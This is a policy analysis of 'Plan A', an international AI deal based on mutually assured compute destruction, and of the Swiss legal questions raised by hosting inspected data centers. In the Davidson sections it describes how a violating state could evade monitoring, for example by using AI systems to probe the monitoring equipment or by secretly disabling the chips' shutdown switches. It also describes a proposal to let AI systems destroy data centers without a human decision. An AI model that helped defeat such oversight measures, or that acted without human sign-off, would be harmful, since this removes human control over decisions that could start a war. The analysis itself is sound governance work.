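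Under mutually assured compute destruction, each rival would be able to destroy or disable the other's new data centers. The plan combines two methods:

- **A continuing signal.** Chips in US data centers would need to keep receiving a code from China, and chips in Chinese data centers a code from the United States. If the rival stopped sending the code, the chips would stop working.
- **Exposed locations.** The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. Hamamoto explains that the authors chose the third countries where each owner's sites would be least secure against its rival's military.

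Using the signal would kill no one, but someone might find a way to hack it. The locations are harder to fake. If the deal collapsed, US and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese data centers in Canada. Kokotajlo expects that the staff would destroy their own chips before leaving, to keep the enemy from getting them. Staff at the US data centers in Mongolia would do the same as Chinese forces approached, so nobody would have the chips and few people would have died.

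Kokotajlo contrasts this with data centers in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington. China would have to fire missiles at US territory to destroy them, which could easily start a world war. He admits that destroying data centers in Mongolia or Canada could also start one, but he thinks that's less likely.

Canada would probably side with the rival seizing a site there, whereas Chinese troops seizing one in Mongolia would be invading a sovereign country unless its government had agreed to let them in. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that *AI 2040* treats both countries as convenient locations when they are sovereign states with their own interests. Kokotajlo is open to other hosts. If Canada refused, he would look for another country, and he thinks several would volunteer in return for money and influence.

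The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the scheme is a version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an earlier idea in which states deter each other's most threatening AI projects, wherever they are, with the prospect of sabotage. Under Plan A, each country would also deliberately make its own data centers easy to attack.

### How much faster would a broken deal make the race?

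Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, broadly supports Plan A but doubts that this safeguard would work. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compares the new compute to firewood piled inside a city while a fire burns outside the gates.

His calculation starts from the authors' own estimate that every tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. After *n* tenfold increases, the speed-up is

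5^*n*

In the scenario, compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and about 100-fold again by 2040. Each tenfold increase makes an explosion five times faster, so it would run 5² = 25 times faster in 2033 than in 2030, and 5⁴ = 625 times faster in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040.

The factor of five is a guess, because nobody has observed an intelligence explosion. If the true factor were two, the explosion of 2040 would be only 16 times faster and would take about three weeks. A rival would still have to notice the violation, decide what to do and act within that time, and Davidson sees a problem with each step.

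### Noticing a violation

Davidson thinks a delay of several days could give the violator time to finish the explosion, or to copy its model weights and research results to a safe place before losing its data centers. It would then have a head start in the race to rebuild.

Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, asked whether anyone would notice a violation quickly enough. Kokotajlo answered that publishing the logs in real time would let rival companies, foreign governments and the public all raise the alarm at once. If the only check were a monthly visit from government auditors, a company could do what it liked between visits.

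This deals with slow inspectors but not with false logs. In Davidson's scenario, a violator would first attack the monitoring equipment, perhaps using millions of expert-level AI systems to search for weaknesses. He suggests that developers everywhere should build their models to refuse such work, but acknowledges that the people who strengthen the equipment also have to study its weaknesses.

### Destroying the machines in time

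A violator could prepare for its rival's response. Davidson imagines one that secretly disables the shutdown mechanism in its chips, then disrupts the rival's military operations and air-drops troops to defend its data centers. He proposes that no country have forces in or near the country that hosts its machines.

Kokotajlo generally answers doubts about either method by proposing to use both. He has found that some people distrust a technical switch because someone might bypass it, while others can't imagine the United States agreeing to build data centers in Mongolia. Using both helps if they fail for different reasons, but a violator with months to prepare could look for ways around the chips' switch and the troops at the same time.

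The scheme is harder to enforce with a third major power. Suppose Europe catches up with the United States and China. It might put some of its data centers within reach of US forces and the rest within reach of Chinese forces. The United States could then destroy only some of them and would have to trust China, its main rival, to destroy the others. China and Europe could also break the deal together, and the United States could not stop them.

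A location that solves this problem is hard to find, because a site very close to one power is usually far from another. Chips that needed a signal from every major power to run would solve it in theory, but any one of those governments could then shut down everyone else's machines, and each new member would add another way for the system to fail.

Kokotajlo concedes that this part would be hard to negotiate. He wants the major powers to be able to destroy the compute, since they might not keep to the deal otherwise, but he doesn't want North Korea to have that ability. A host country would gain some of that ability because the machines were on its territory. He expects complicated talks about who gets how much access and who can destroy what. He finds it "very plausible that all of that will fall through", although he says he isn't especially worried about it.

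### Deciding to act

Davidson worries most that a government would be able to destroy its rival's data centers but would choose not to. The scheme's name recalls mutually assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would launch nuclear weapons because the other would launch its own in return. With data centers, the same fear of retaliation works against the deal, because if the United States broke it, China might leave the US data centers alone to avoid losing its own.

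A simple model shows what China would have to weigh. Let *p* be the probability, in China's judgement, that the US project will end in catastrophe, and let *D* be the damage that this would do to China. Let *s* be the chance that destroying the data centers would prevent the catastrophe, and *C* the cost to China of losing its own data centers in return. China has reason to act only if

*p* × *s* × *D* > *C*

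If losing the data centers would do a tenth as much harm as the catastrophe, and destroying the American ones would have a 50% chance of preventing it, China would have to put the risk of catastrophe above 20% before destroying them was worthwhile. As the economy relied more on AI each year, the harm from losing the data centers (*C*) would rise, and so would the risk a country would have to see before it acted.

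According to Davidson, carrying out the threat would destroy most of the physical economy, not only data centers. A violator that kept its chip factories and robots could rebuild quickly, so the plan puts those in exposed zones too. China would also have a particular reason to hesitate, because it would lose ground to the United States. By 2040, the deal would have given China 20% of the world's compute and the United States 35%. Each country would keep a protected reserve in line with its position before the deal. If only the reserves survived, China's compute would fall from more than half of the American total to a tenth of it.

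Kokotajlo agrees that destroying the data centers would cause a huge loss, and thinks that it should. If the loss were small, governments would threaten to destroy them over tariffs. He wants destruction to be a last resort, used only against something a government fears even more, with smaller disputes left to ordinary diplomacy.

Kokotajlo also accepts that the threat could fail. In one case he describes, a new US president supports companies that believe they have found a safe way to build superintelligence. Other governments have doubts but are not frightened enough to wreck their economies, and the United States goes ahead. He still prefers this to having no deal, because researchers would have had several more years to study the dangers.

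Whether he is right depends on how dangerous the world would have been without a deal. As Forethought points out, if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented any explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10%, a deal that piled up compute and then collapsed could create a new danger.

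Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers as soon as they detect a violation, without waiting for a human decision. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy both countries' machines before anyone checked it.

He would rather start with a different deal, under which governments ban new data centers and chip factories and let companies improve their software slowly. Much less new compute would be built, so there would be far less need to put it in Mongolia or Canada for a rival to inspect. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative. His main objection is that a government can destroy a data center but can't make people forget an algorithm. He also values extra compute because the safest methods of building AI may be much less efficient than the others.

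### Who decides what counts as a violation?

Some violations would be obvious, such as blocking the inspectors. Others would depend on expert opinion, and the United States and China may disagree about whether a new training method is dangerous. An essay on the plan, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, criticises it for having no procedure to settle such disputes.

In one example from the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let AI systems pick up new skills while they work. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban because tests done before a model's release would no longer show what it could do later. The two presidents threaten each other and bargain until China agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

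This outcome depends on bargaining power, and the essay asks, "Is the plan to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis?" Agreements normally leave less room for such bargaining. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a procedure for settling disputes that is supposed to work differently from a contest of strength.

One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better idea. The author thought openness combined with the power to destroy compute would be a significant improvement on the current situation, even if governments had to handle each dispute as it came.

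The critic answered that the lack of structure would stop governments from signing. They would be giving their greatest rival power over their economies, and the rival might use it for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China depended less on AI chips than the United States did, it could gain an advantage by triggering the destruction of both sides' machines. Nuclear deterrence also has a clear warning signal, because radar can detect missiles in flight, whereas here the warning might come from a panel of experts who disagreed with one another.

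This criticism seems to me stronger than the reply to it, and it applies even to penalties much milder than destruction. If the only penalty for a violation were a halt in chip deliveries, someone would still have to decide whether a violation had occurred. A procedure for deciding this would be hard to design because the United States and China are each likely to reject a tie-breaking vote that the other might control.

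### A joint project

Rivals could also build one data center and run it together, as European countries do with the physics laboratory CERN. But under Plan A, companies keep competing and each government regulates its own companies.

A joint project would make inspection much simpler. American and Chinese engineers would work in the same building every day, see the same records and notice if someone connected new machines. The two countries wouldn't have to publish their research to reassure each other, so fewer dangerous methods would reach outsiders. Other countries could join and have a say in what the project built.

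The partners would have to agree on what to train, who could use the results and what to do when they disagreed, so they would need the missing decision procedure from the first day. Each partner would be tempted to take the project's best ideas home to a secret site. CERN has an easier task, because its founding convention excludes military work and requires it to make its results generally available.

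The location of a joint project would matter even more than under Plan A, because whoever controlled the site could seize the world's only large collection of training chips. A single accident or badly designed model could also affect every partner. The project would work as a check only if the partners gave up large-scale training everywhere else, and inspectors would still have to visit ordinary data centers to confirm that they had.

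### A neutral host such as Switzerland

Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal to put data centers in Switzerland so that rival powers can inspect them. The Swiss facility is an illustration, chosen because Switzerland is neutral and has long hosted arms-control talks.

A Swiss site would work better for inspection than for Plan A's threat of destruction. The United States and China could both plausibly accept Swiss officials at the gate. But Chinese forces could not easily reach a US data center in Switzerland, while a Chinese one would be much more exposed to the United States and its allies. Switzerland would therefore not provide the balance of vulnerability that mutually assured compute destruction depends on.

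Chips that needed a continuing signal to run could restore some of that balance, since China could disable the American machines from Beijing. But if the owner had secretly defeated the switch, China would have no cruder method to fall back on. The treaty could instead require the Swiss authorities to cut the power when an agreed body found a violation. Unlike destruction, a power cut is reversible, so governments might be more willing to order one, and a mistake would do much less harm. But both rivals would then depend on Switzerland to act against the wishes of a great power.

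Switzerland could also hold only a small part of the world's AI compute. If the United States and China each put one large data center there, inspectors could practise counting chips and checking records, observed by a host that both sides accepted. But the inspectors would still need access to the much larger number of machines in the United States and China to show that neither country was breaking a limit on training.

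## What would a host such as Switzerland have to allow, and what would it risk?

Switzerland would have to make exceptions to two criminal prohibitions before foreign inspectors could work in the hypothetical Swiss data center. A Chinese official who inspected it without permission could go to prison, and so could the employee who let the official in. Switzerland would also have to decide how much of its authority over the building to give up.

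### Official acts for a foreign state

Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code makes it a crime to carry out activities for a foreign state on Swiss territory without lawful authority, if those activities are the responsibility of a public authority or official. It also covers such activities for a foreign organisation, which might include an international inspectorate, and anyone who helps with them. The penalty is a fine or up to three years in prison, with a minimum of one year in prison in serious cases.

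Switzerland introduced the ban in 1935 to stop foreign espionage, according to Mondaq's *New precedent does not provide clear guidance*, a legal commentary on a recent case. Earlier that year, Nazi agents had abducted the exiled journalist Berthold Jacob from Basel. In November 2021 the Federal Supreme Court upheld a financial manager's conviction under the ban for giving client files to the US Department of Justice. Staff at the Swiss site would need legal advice before answering a similar US request.

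Under Swiss law, an act is official because of its nature, so a private auditor can also violate Article 271. *Erteilung einer Bewilligung im Sinne von Artikel 271 Ziffer 1* (2016), a decision by the Swiss justice department (EJPD), concerns a former bank that was a defendant in two London lawsuits. The bank asked whether it could hire an expert on Swiss banking and submit the expert's report to the English court. The department replied that the bank needed no permit, because the court had not threatened criminal penalties and any private party may hire an expert.

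By the same reasoning, an auditor who counted chips because the owner's purchase contract allowed it would probably be acting privately. If a US law required the owner to admit the auditor or face criminal penalties, the visit would look more like an official inspection. But the 2016 decision dealt with civil lawsuits, so a Swiss court might see chip audits differently.

### Who can give permission

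Each government department can authorise exceptions to Article 271 in its own area, but it must refer cases of political or other fundamental importance to the Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet. A request to admit Chinese or American inspectors would surely go to the Federal Council.

The permits can be narrow. In February 2022, the Bundesamt für Justiz's *Erteilung einer Bewilligung im Sinne von Artikel 271 Ziffer 1* allowed a court in Bermuda to question two witnesses and an expert in Switzerland by video for a limited period. The permit forbade any coercion and let each person withdraw consent at any time.

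Inspections that depended on the owner's consent would be useless for verification, because an owner with something to hide could withdraw consent before the inspectors found it. A permit might be enough for a single demonstration that everyone wanted to succeed. For routine inspections, Switzerland would need a treaty that gave the inspectors legal authority and required the owner to admit them.

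### Trade secrets

Article 273 of the Swiss Criminal Code makes it a crime to make a manufacturing or trade secret available to a foreign agency, organisation or company, or to try to obtain one for them. The law firm CMS notes that the ban applies wherever the offence takes place. An inspector could therefore break it in Beijing by handing over notes taken in a Swiss server hall.

The case of Marc Rich & Co, a foreign-controlled commodity trader in the Swiss town of Zug, helps define what counts as a protected secret. In August 1983 the company sent most of its oil-trading records for 1980 and 1981 to the US authorities. Swiss prosecutors seized the rest before it left the country. According to EJPD's *JAAC 51.5* (1985), the justice department's analysis of the case, a company may waive protection for its own secrets but not for those of others based in Switzerland. The article does not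 normally cover foreign companies' secrets, unless they have especially close ties to Switzerland.

The US owner of the hypothetical data center could agree to show inspectors its own equipment and records, but it could not agree on behalf of a Swiss bank that rented some of the chips. A German customer would have much less protection under this article. The owner could ask every Swiss customer for consent in the rental contract, or it could keep those customers' work on machines that inspectors would not examine, which would leave a gap in the inspection.

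An inspector could commit the offence by passing on information while accepting that it might be a protected secret, even without setting out to steal anything.

Prosecutors need the Federal Council's authorisation to bring such a case to court. In 1985 the council refused to authorise charges against Marc Rich's directors, although the justice department thought they had probably broken the law. The council saw the affair mainly as an American violation of Swiss sovereignty. A future council might be equally lenient with inspectors, but few inspectors would want to rely on that, so the treaty should state which information they may take home.

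### Foreign inspectors whom Switzerland already admits

Swiss law already lets some foreign officials inspect private companies. droit-bilingue.ch's *Federal Act of 15 December 2000 on Medicinal Products and Medical Devices* (2000), an unofficial edition of the statute, lists four conditions for foreign drug inspectors:

- They may check only compliance with rules on medicines and medical devices.
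- They may use the results only in administrative proceedings to enforce those rules.
- The company must consent.
- They must give the Swiss regulator, Swissmedic, their report in English or an official Swiss language.

The foreign authority must also notify the regulator beforehand. It no longer needs a permit from the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs, as Swissmedic's *Cross-border inspections* explains. A company that sells medicine abroad has a strong reason to consent, since a foreign regulator could otherwise keep its products off the market. The owner of a data center would have no such reason unless refusing meant losing something, such as its next delivery of chips.

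The rules for banks come closer to what AI inspectors would need. FINMA's *On-site supervisory reviews*, a guide by the Swiss financial regulator, explains that a foreign supervisor may qualify for such a review if it is responsible for the institution as its home supervisor, or for the institution's activities in the supervisor's own country. A US agency that regulated the owner of the Swiss data center might qualify under a similar rule. China would not, because it supervises neither the American owner nor the work done at the data center for non-Chinese customers.

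FINMA normally collects information on individual clients itself and passes it to the foreign supervisor. But it may let the foreign supervisor responsible for an entire banking group read a limited number of client files. According to the law as published on droit-bilingue.ch, the files must be selected at random using criteria set in advance, and FINMA may accompany the foreign officials. An AI treaty could use the same method for records of computing jobs. Inspectors would get a sample that the data center's owner could not choose, and Swiss officials would watch what they did with it.

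Switzerland also admits international nuclear and chemical-weapons inspectors under treaties, so foreign inspection is compatible with Swiss sovereignty. But each arrangement covers a particular subject, and none covers AI compute.

### What neutrality requires

The law of neutrality mostly concerns wars between states. Under the Hague Convention of 1907 on neutrality in land war, the warring parties may not enter neutral territory or move troops or supplies across it. They may not set up stations there to communicate with their forces, and the neutral state must not allow them to. If the neutral state restricts their use of private telegraph and telephone equipment, it must treat both sides alike.

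In peacetime, these rules would not stop Switzerland from hosting American and Chinese data centers or foreign inspectors. But a permanently neutral country should avoid commitments that would draw it into a later war. Switzerland could promise to guard the buildings against everyone, but not to help the United States defend its site as an ally or to help China destroy it.

If the United States and China were at war and the US military used the Swiss chips to choose targets, it would be harder to say whether Switzerland had to stop it. The 1907 convention does not require a neutral state to stop warring parties from using its ordinary telegraph and telephone networks. The United States could argue that rented computing is similar, while China could compare it to a military communications station. The convention's drafters had no reason to consider rented computing, so a treaty should settle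 the question in advance, perhaps by banning military work at the site.

Beyond these legal duties, Switzerland chooses its own neutrality policy. On September 27, 2026, its voters rejected an initiative that would have written a stricter definition of neutrality into the constitution. It would have barred cooperation with military alliances unless Switzerland was under attack or about to be, and banned non-UN sanctions against warring states, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026). Every canton and 70.1% of voters opposed it, according to New Vision's *Swiss reject plan to toughen neutrality* (2026).

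Switzerland's Federal Council can decide case by case whether to join sanctions, as it did when it followed the European Union's measures against Russia. This freedom helps a host that may have to act against a country that breaks a deal. But China might fear that Switzerland would join Western sanctions in a crisis over Taiwan. The treaty could protect the inspections by exempting visas, power and access to the site from any sanctions.

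### A treaty, a headquarters agreement or a digital embassy

Three existing legal forms could provide parts of the arrangement. They protect different things, and the most protective of them could make inspections harder.

| Legal form | What it would suit | When could Swiss officials enter? | When could foreign inspectors enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with named inspection rights | A company's data center | Whenever Swiss law allows | On the terms in the treaty |
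| Headquarters agreement | An international organisation, such as an inspectorate or a joint AI project | Normally only with the organisation's consent | As the organisation's rules allow |
| Digital embassy | A foreign government's data and computers | Only with the guest government's consent | Only with the guest government's consent |

The best fit for the hypothetical site would be a treaty that specifies which inspectors may enter, which rooms they may visit and what they may examine. The owner would remain an ordinary company under Swiss law. Parliament would probably have to pass a law binding the owner, since a treaty between governments might not bind it directly.

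Switzerland has headquarters agreements with international organisations in Geneva. Under these agreements, Swiss police usually need an organisation's consent to enter its premises, and its staff have immunity for their official work. A 2007 Swiss law sets out which bodies can receive these privileges. They are meant for international organisations and similar institutions, so a US cloud company could not expect them.

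CERN has an agreement of this kind. Its founders chose Switzerland to ensure neutrality and international access, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*. A jointly owned US-Chinese data center could follow the same model. If companies kept their own sites, Switzerland could grant a headquarters agreement covering only the inspectorate's offices and laboratory, not the buildings it inspected.

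A digital embassy is computing or data that a state keeps abroad under special legal protection. Under an agreement signed in 2017, Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in a data center in Luxembourg. If an attack disabled its systems at home, Estonia's government could keep working from the copies. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian rooms without Estonia's consent. Monaco later made its own agreement with Luxembourg.

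Saudi Arabia wants to offer something similar for AI. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would allow three kinds of hub. A foreign government could run a "private hub" for its own use, with privileges like those of an embassy. In an "extended hub", a company would run the site under an agreement with a foreign government, and that government's law would apply. In a "virtual hub", a provider would hold customers' data under the law of a chosen foreign state.

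The extended hub is closest to the Swiss example. If Switzerland copied it, US law could apply inside the American data center, and a US court might get its records more easily. But a Chinese inspector would gain no right to enter.

Switzerland also supports a global framework for such arrangements. *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (Digital Watch, 2026) reports that the World Economic Forum described its plans for one at a session in Davos in January 2026. The Forum intended to publish a draft that April and consult on it for a year. Alexandre Fasel, a senior Swiss diplomat, compared the framework to the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the treaty that protects embassies. Fasel also promoted Switzerland as a host, citing its neutrality, stability and scientific expertise.

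In a session on how a country could keep control of data stored abroad, Cathy Li of the World Economic Forum suggested that governments might keep training and training data at home and send only inference abroad. That would suit a government worried about its secrets. But arms-control inspectors care most about large training runs, and few of those would then take place in Switzerland.

### Inviolability and the right of entry

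Digital embassies depend on inviolability, which legally bars the host state's officials from entering the premises without consent. Inspections conflict with this protection because they require a right of entry that the owner and its government cannot withdraw.

If Switzerland gave the US data center the status of an embassy, Swiss authorities could no longer search it without permission from the US government, which would be the government under suspicion. China would be better off if the data center were an ordinary Swiss company, which Swiss police could search with a warrant.

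The drafters could make customers' data and model weights inviolable, and so off limits to Swiss officials, while keeping the server hall, loading docks and power room under Swiss law. The inspectors' notes, cameras and measuring devices would need similar protection from tampering by the owner or the Swiss police.

If the United States insisted on protection for the whole building, it could consent to inspections in the treaty itself. That consent would have to last as long as the treaty. Inspectors still could not force their way in, but refusing them entry would be a clear violation, which the treaty could penalize.

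Emergency access to the data center would need its own rule. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations presumes consent to enter a consulate during a fire or similar disaster, but the convention on embassies has no such exception. The consular rule would be better for a building full of high-voltage equipment, though a government might stage a fire to get its agents inside. Inspectors could reduce that risk by recording who entered and checking the inspection seals afterwards.

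### What the agreement would have to settle

Surprise inspections would be impossible if inspectors had to apply for a visa before each visit, so Switzerland could issue each inspector a long-term visa upon accepting them. Switzerland belongs to the Schengen area, whose members share visa rules and lists of people to refuse entry, so it would need an exception if another member had banned a Chinese inspector it had accepted. Its ability to issue visas valid only in Switzerland would help.

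Existing procedures are too slow for surprise visits. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, asks Swiss audit firms to announce planned audits abroad four to six weeks ahead so that it can get the other country's permission. The treaty would have to require only hours of notice and let Switzerland check inspectors' identities without delaying the visit.

**Immunities and equipment.** Inspectors would need protection from arrest and prosecution for their official work, including under Articles 271 and 273. Complete immunity would go too far, because an inspector could then sell a trade secret without being prosecuted in Switzerland. The treaty could limit immunity to authorised tasks and require the inspector's employer to waive it after serious misconduct. The parties would also have to approve the inspectors' equipment in advance, or Swiss customs might delay it at the border.

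**Liability.** An inspector might shut down the data center by damaging a cooling pipe or disconnecting the wrong cable. If each of the 100,000 chips rented for $3 an hour, a one-day shutdown would cost the owner $7.2 million in rent. The owner could not easily sue an inspector with immunity. The treaty parties could pay into a fund that covers such losses, and an independent panel could reject inflated claims.

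If the treaty allowed Switzerland to cut a data center's power after a violation, it would have to specify who gives the order and how quickly the grid operator must obey. It would also need a separate rule for energy shortages. Otherwise, a US company that lost power during a winter shortage might suspect that Switzerland was punishing it or using the shortage as an excuse to favor China.

In a crisis, the owner might want to destroy its chips before a rival could seize them, while Switzerland might prefer to lock the building and post guards outside. If either rival withdrew from the treaty, the chips would still be in Switzerland. A notice period of several months, with the machines switched off and sealed, would give the parties time to negotiate or remove the hardware under supervision.

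The treaty would also have to limit Switzerland's emergency powers. The Swiss constitution lets the Federal Council act in some crises without waiting for a new law, and the council used this power in rescuing the bank Credit Suisse in 2023. A foreign owner would want a promise that the council would not use that power to seize the chips.

### Money and leverage

Kokotajlo thinks money and influence would attract hosts. Switzerland would earn much less than the cost of the hardware suggests, because most of the billions spent on the Swiss site would go to chip companies abroad. It would gain tax revenue, construction work, and payments for land and electricity. It could also ask for part of the computing time. A 5% share would give Swiss universities and companies the equivalent of 5,000 chips.

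The political influence might matter more. A company can't move a large data center quickly or cheaply once it is built. Brookings warns that host states could use this dependence to gain leverage over American decisions during diplomatic disputes. This leverage is part of what would make hosting attractive to a small country.

A neutral host could use its leverage over the data centers only sparingly. If Switzerland threatened to shut down an American site over a tax dispute, China would see that Switzerland might do the same to a Chinese one. The leverage would be more useful for getting both governments to keep to the treaty. Hosting would also add to Switzerland's long-standing work as a mediator. *Neutrality Initiative*, the Swiss government's guide to the September vote, lists that work among the benefits of neutrality.

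### Attack and pressure

A host would risk physical attacks on its data centers, and such attacks have already happened in the Middle East. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services sites there in response to a US military operation. The attack damaged buildings and interrupted their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Iranian state media claimed that Iran had attacked the Bahrain site because the site supported US military and intelligence operations.

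Switzerland is much safer from such an attack than Bahrain is from Iran. Long-range drones would have to cross other European countries to reach it, and an attacker would risk a wider war. But Brookings points out that damage to the cooling systems, transformers or generators could be enough to stop the machines, even if the server hall is intact. Saboteurs already in the country could attack a substation, and hackers could try to do the same from abroad.

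Stronger walls, underground halls and air defences cost a great deal and may not stop repeated attacks by cheap drones. Brookings concludes that no agreement with a host state can guarantee a data center's physical safety. Nor can an agreement guarantee the safety of the Swiss people who live and work nearby. They would bear some of the risk of a conflict between much larger countries, so the treaty should at least oblige both rivals not to attack the site. Switzerland should refuse any arrangement that, like Plan A's, deliberately leaves a rival able to destroy the machines.

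Economic pressure seems more likely than an attack. In the Marc Rich case, a US authority fined the company $50,000 a day, froze $55 million of its assets and threatened to block potentially more than $1 billion. The company gave in, although its directors knew that the files contained other companies' secrets. Switzerland protested and kept the files it had seized. The United States finally made a formal request for legal assistance in June 1984, but it received the documents only five months later because it had kept its sanctions in place.

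Switzerland thus defended its procedure, but most of the files had already left. US influence would be even greater with the hypothetical data center, because the parent company, its executives and most of its assets would be in the United States.

A large country can also put pressure on Switzerland directly. In August 2025 the United States imposed a 39% tariff on many Swiss goods, and that November agreed to cut the rate to 15%. If Switzerland had to decide alone whether to shut down an American data center, the threat of similar tariffs could influence its decision. The Federal Council would be in a stronger position if an international body found a violation and the treaty then required Switzerland to act.

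### Electricity, chips and votes

The hypothetical site might need about 150 megawatts, including cooling. Over a year, that comes to

0.15 gigawatts × 8,760 hours ≈ 1.3 terawatt-hours

Switzerland uses roughly 57 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, so one site would add a little over 2%. A Chinese site of the same size would double that. The country could probably supply this much, but it usually imports electricity in winter, and a new grid connection could take years. The hypothetical site would have ten times as many chips as Switzerland's largest public supercomputer, Alps in Lugano, which has about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips.

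Under current US rules, the American owner could easily put Nvidia's best chips in a Swiss building, but a Chinese company would generally need a licence. It could bring Huawei chips instead. However, the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate US export controls, even outside China, so Swiss companies might hesitate to install or repair them. For a balanced arrangement, the United States would have to license chips for the Chinese site or exempt the companies that serviced it from those controls.

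Swiss politicians have shown more interest in storing other countries' data than in hosting inspections. When the European Union announced plans in 2025 for a "CERN for AI", the responsible Swiss ministry told Swissinfo that it was "generally open" to such work but was holding no concrete talks about participating or hosting. The plans were meant for EU members and did not concern arms control.

Swiss voters might also have to approve the treaty. If it contained important new legal rules, or required Parliament to pass a law, opponents could demand a referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days. The vote of September 2026 suggests that most Swiss people accept a flexible kind of neutrality, but we can't tell from it whether they would accept foreign inspectors with legal immunity, or a building that used 2% of the country's electricity and might become a target in a war between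 other countries.

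## Whose inspectors would go in?

The inspectors could be Swiss, American or Chinese officials, or work for an intergovernmental organisation. The choice affects who sees the results, who can keep a particular inspector out, and whether anyone has the authority to declare a violation.

The table compares five possible arrangements. The column on refusing a person is about designation, the procedure by which the inspected state accepts or rejects each named inspector.

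| Whose inspectors? | Who employs them? | Who receives the findings? | Who can refuse a person? | Who judges a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host's regulators | The host state | The host state, which passes on what the treaty requires | Normally only the host state | The host's authorities and courts, under the host's own law |
| Each rival's own officials | The inspecting government | The inspecting government, usually with a copy for the inspected state | The inspected state | Each government for itself |
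| Mixed national teams | Two or more governments | All the governments on the team | The inspected state, and perhaps the government that asked for the inspection | The governments together, if they can agree |
| An international inspectorate | An international organisation | The organisation and the inspected state | The inspected state | The organisation's governing board |
| A regional or third-state body | A regional organisation, or a government outside the rivalry | The body's members, or the parties to the treaty | Depends on the treaty | A regional court or commission, or the parties to the treaty |

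### What past treaties have used

Researchers at the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden have counted how often arms-control agreements use different kinds of inspectors. Their paper, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari), uses the centre's database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. It distinguishes three models: the parties inspect each other, use the treaty to create an inspection organisation, or give the job to an existing one.

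Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time and an organisation's inspectors 4.9% of the time. Multilateral treaties used an organisation's inspectors 47.4% of the time. If every mechanism in the database is either bilateral or multilateral, these percentages imply that 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones used an organisation's inspectors. These numbers are small, and many of the mechanisms come from the same treaties. The study also grew out of a two-day workshop in April 2026, so its findings are best treated as preliminary.

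The researchers give two reasons for the pattern. Hundreds of governments can't manage visits to each other as easily as two can, and a neutral organisation's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. They conclude that a multilateral AI treaty needs its own inspectorate. Their figures support this less strongly than they first appear to, because more than half of the multilateral mechanisms did not use an organisation's inspectors. An agreement between only the United States and China about data centers in Switzerland would also resemble the bilateral treaties more than the multilateral ones.

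International organisations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as governments that inspected each other. The researchers would therefore make continuous monitoring the main check on AI compute and send inspectors when something looked wrong. But the kind of treaty may explain part of the difference. Cameras and seals suit nuclear material that stays in one place for years, and international organisations usually monitor such material.

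The study also covered challenge inspections, which a government requests when it suspects a violation. The researchers published no figures on these inspections but observe that governments tend not to request one when a great power protects the suspect. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. That would suit a small host such as Switzerland, though someone would still have to decide how unusual the activity must be.

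### The host's own regulators

Swiss officials would be the easiest inspectors to send. They would need no visas and no exemption from the Swiss ban on official acts for a foreign state. If Parliament had passed a suitable law, they could have the police open a room that the owner refused to open.

Swiss inspectors would report their findings to the Swiss government. China and the United States would learn only what Switzerland chose to tell them or the treaty required it to report. A Swiss authority would decide whether the owner had broken Swiss law, and the owner could appeal to a Swiss court. But that decision would not settle whether the United States had broken its agreement with China.

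The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, has long had to decide how far to trust national regulators. Under its standard agreement for countries without nuclear weapons, each country keeps accounts of its nuclear material. The agency uses these accounts as fully as it can, but it also takes its own measurements. It considers how independent the operators are of the national accounting system when deciding how often to inspect. By that test, Swiss regulators checking an American company would count as more independent than American regulators checking the same company in Texas.

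China might still want to see for itself, since the site's tax revenue and the threat of US tariffs could make Swiss officials lenient.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Cambridge researcher Belfield nevertheless starts with national regulators, noting that companies already have some duties to report large data centers and training runs to governments. Auditors could next receive regular reports on how the chips are being used, without customers' names. Regulators could later visit to check that nobody had tampered with the chips, and compare what they found with the reports. In the Swiss case, this would give foreign inspectors records to check when they arrived.

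### Each rival's own officials

Plan A relies on reciprocal inspection, in which each party's own officials inspect the other's sites. The United States and Russia did this under New START, a 2010 treaty that limited their long-range nuclear weapons. (The visits stopped in 2020 and the treaty has since expired.)

Each government gave the other a list of inspectors, all its own citizens, and could object to names on the other's list. Under START I, an earlier treaty, each list could hold up to 400 inspectors. Because the two sides settled the names in advance, a government could choose a team for a visit without waiting for the other to approve each person.

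Each year, New START also allowed each side ten "Type One" inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, and eight "Type Two" inspections, at sites with only non-deployed ones. By October of the treaty's second year, the United States had used 14 of its 18 inspections and Russia 12, according to the US State Department's *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*.

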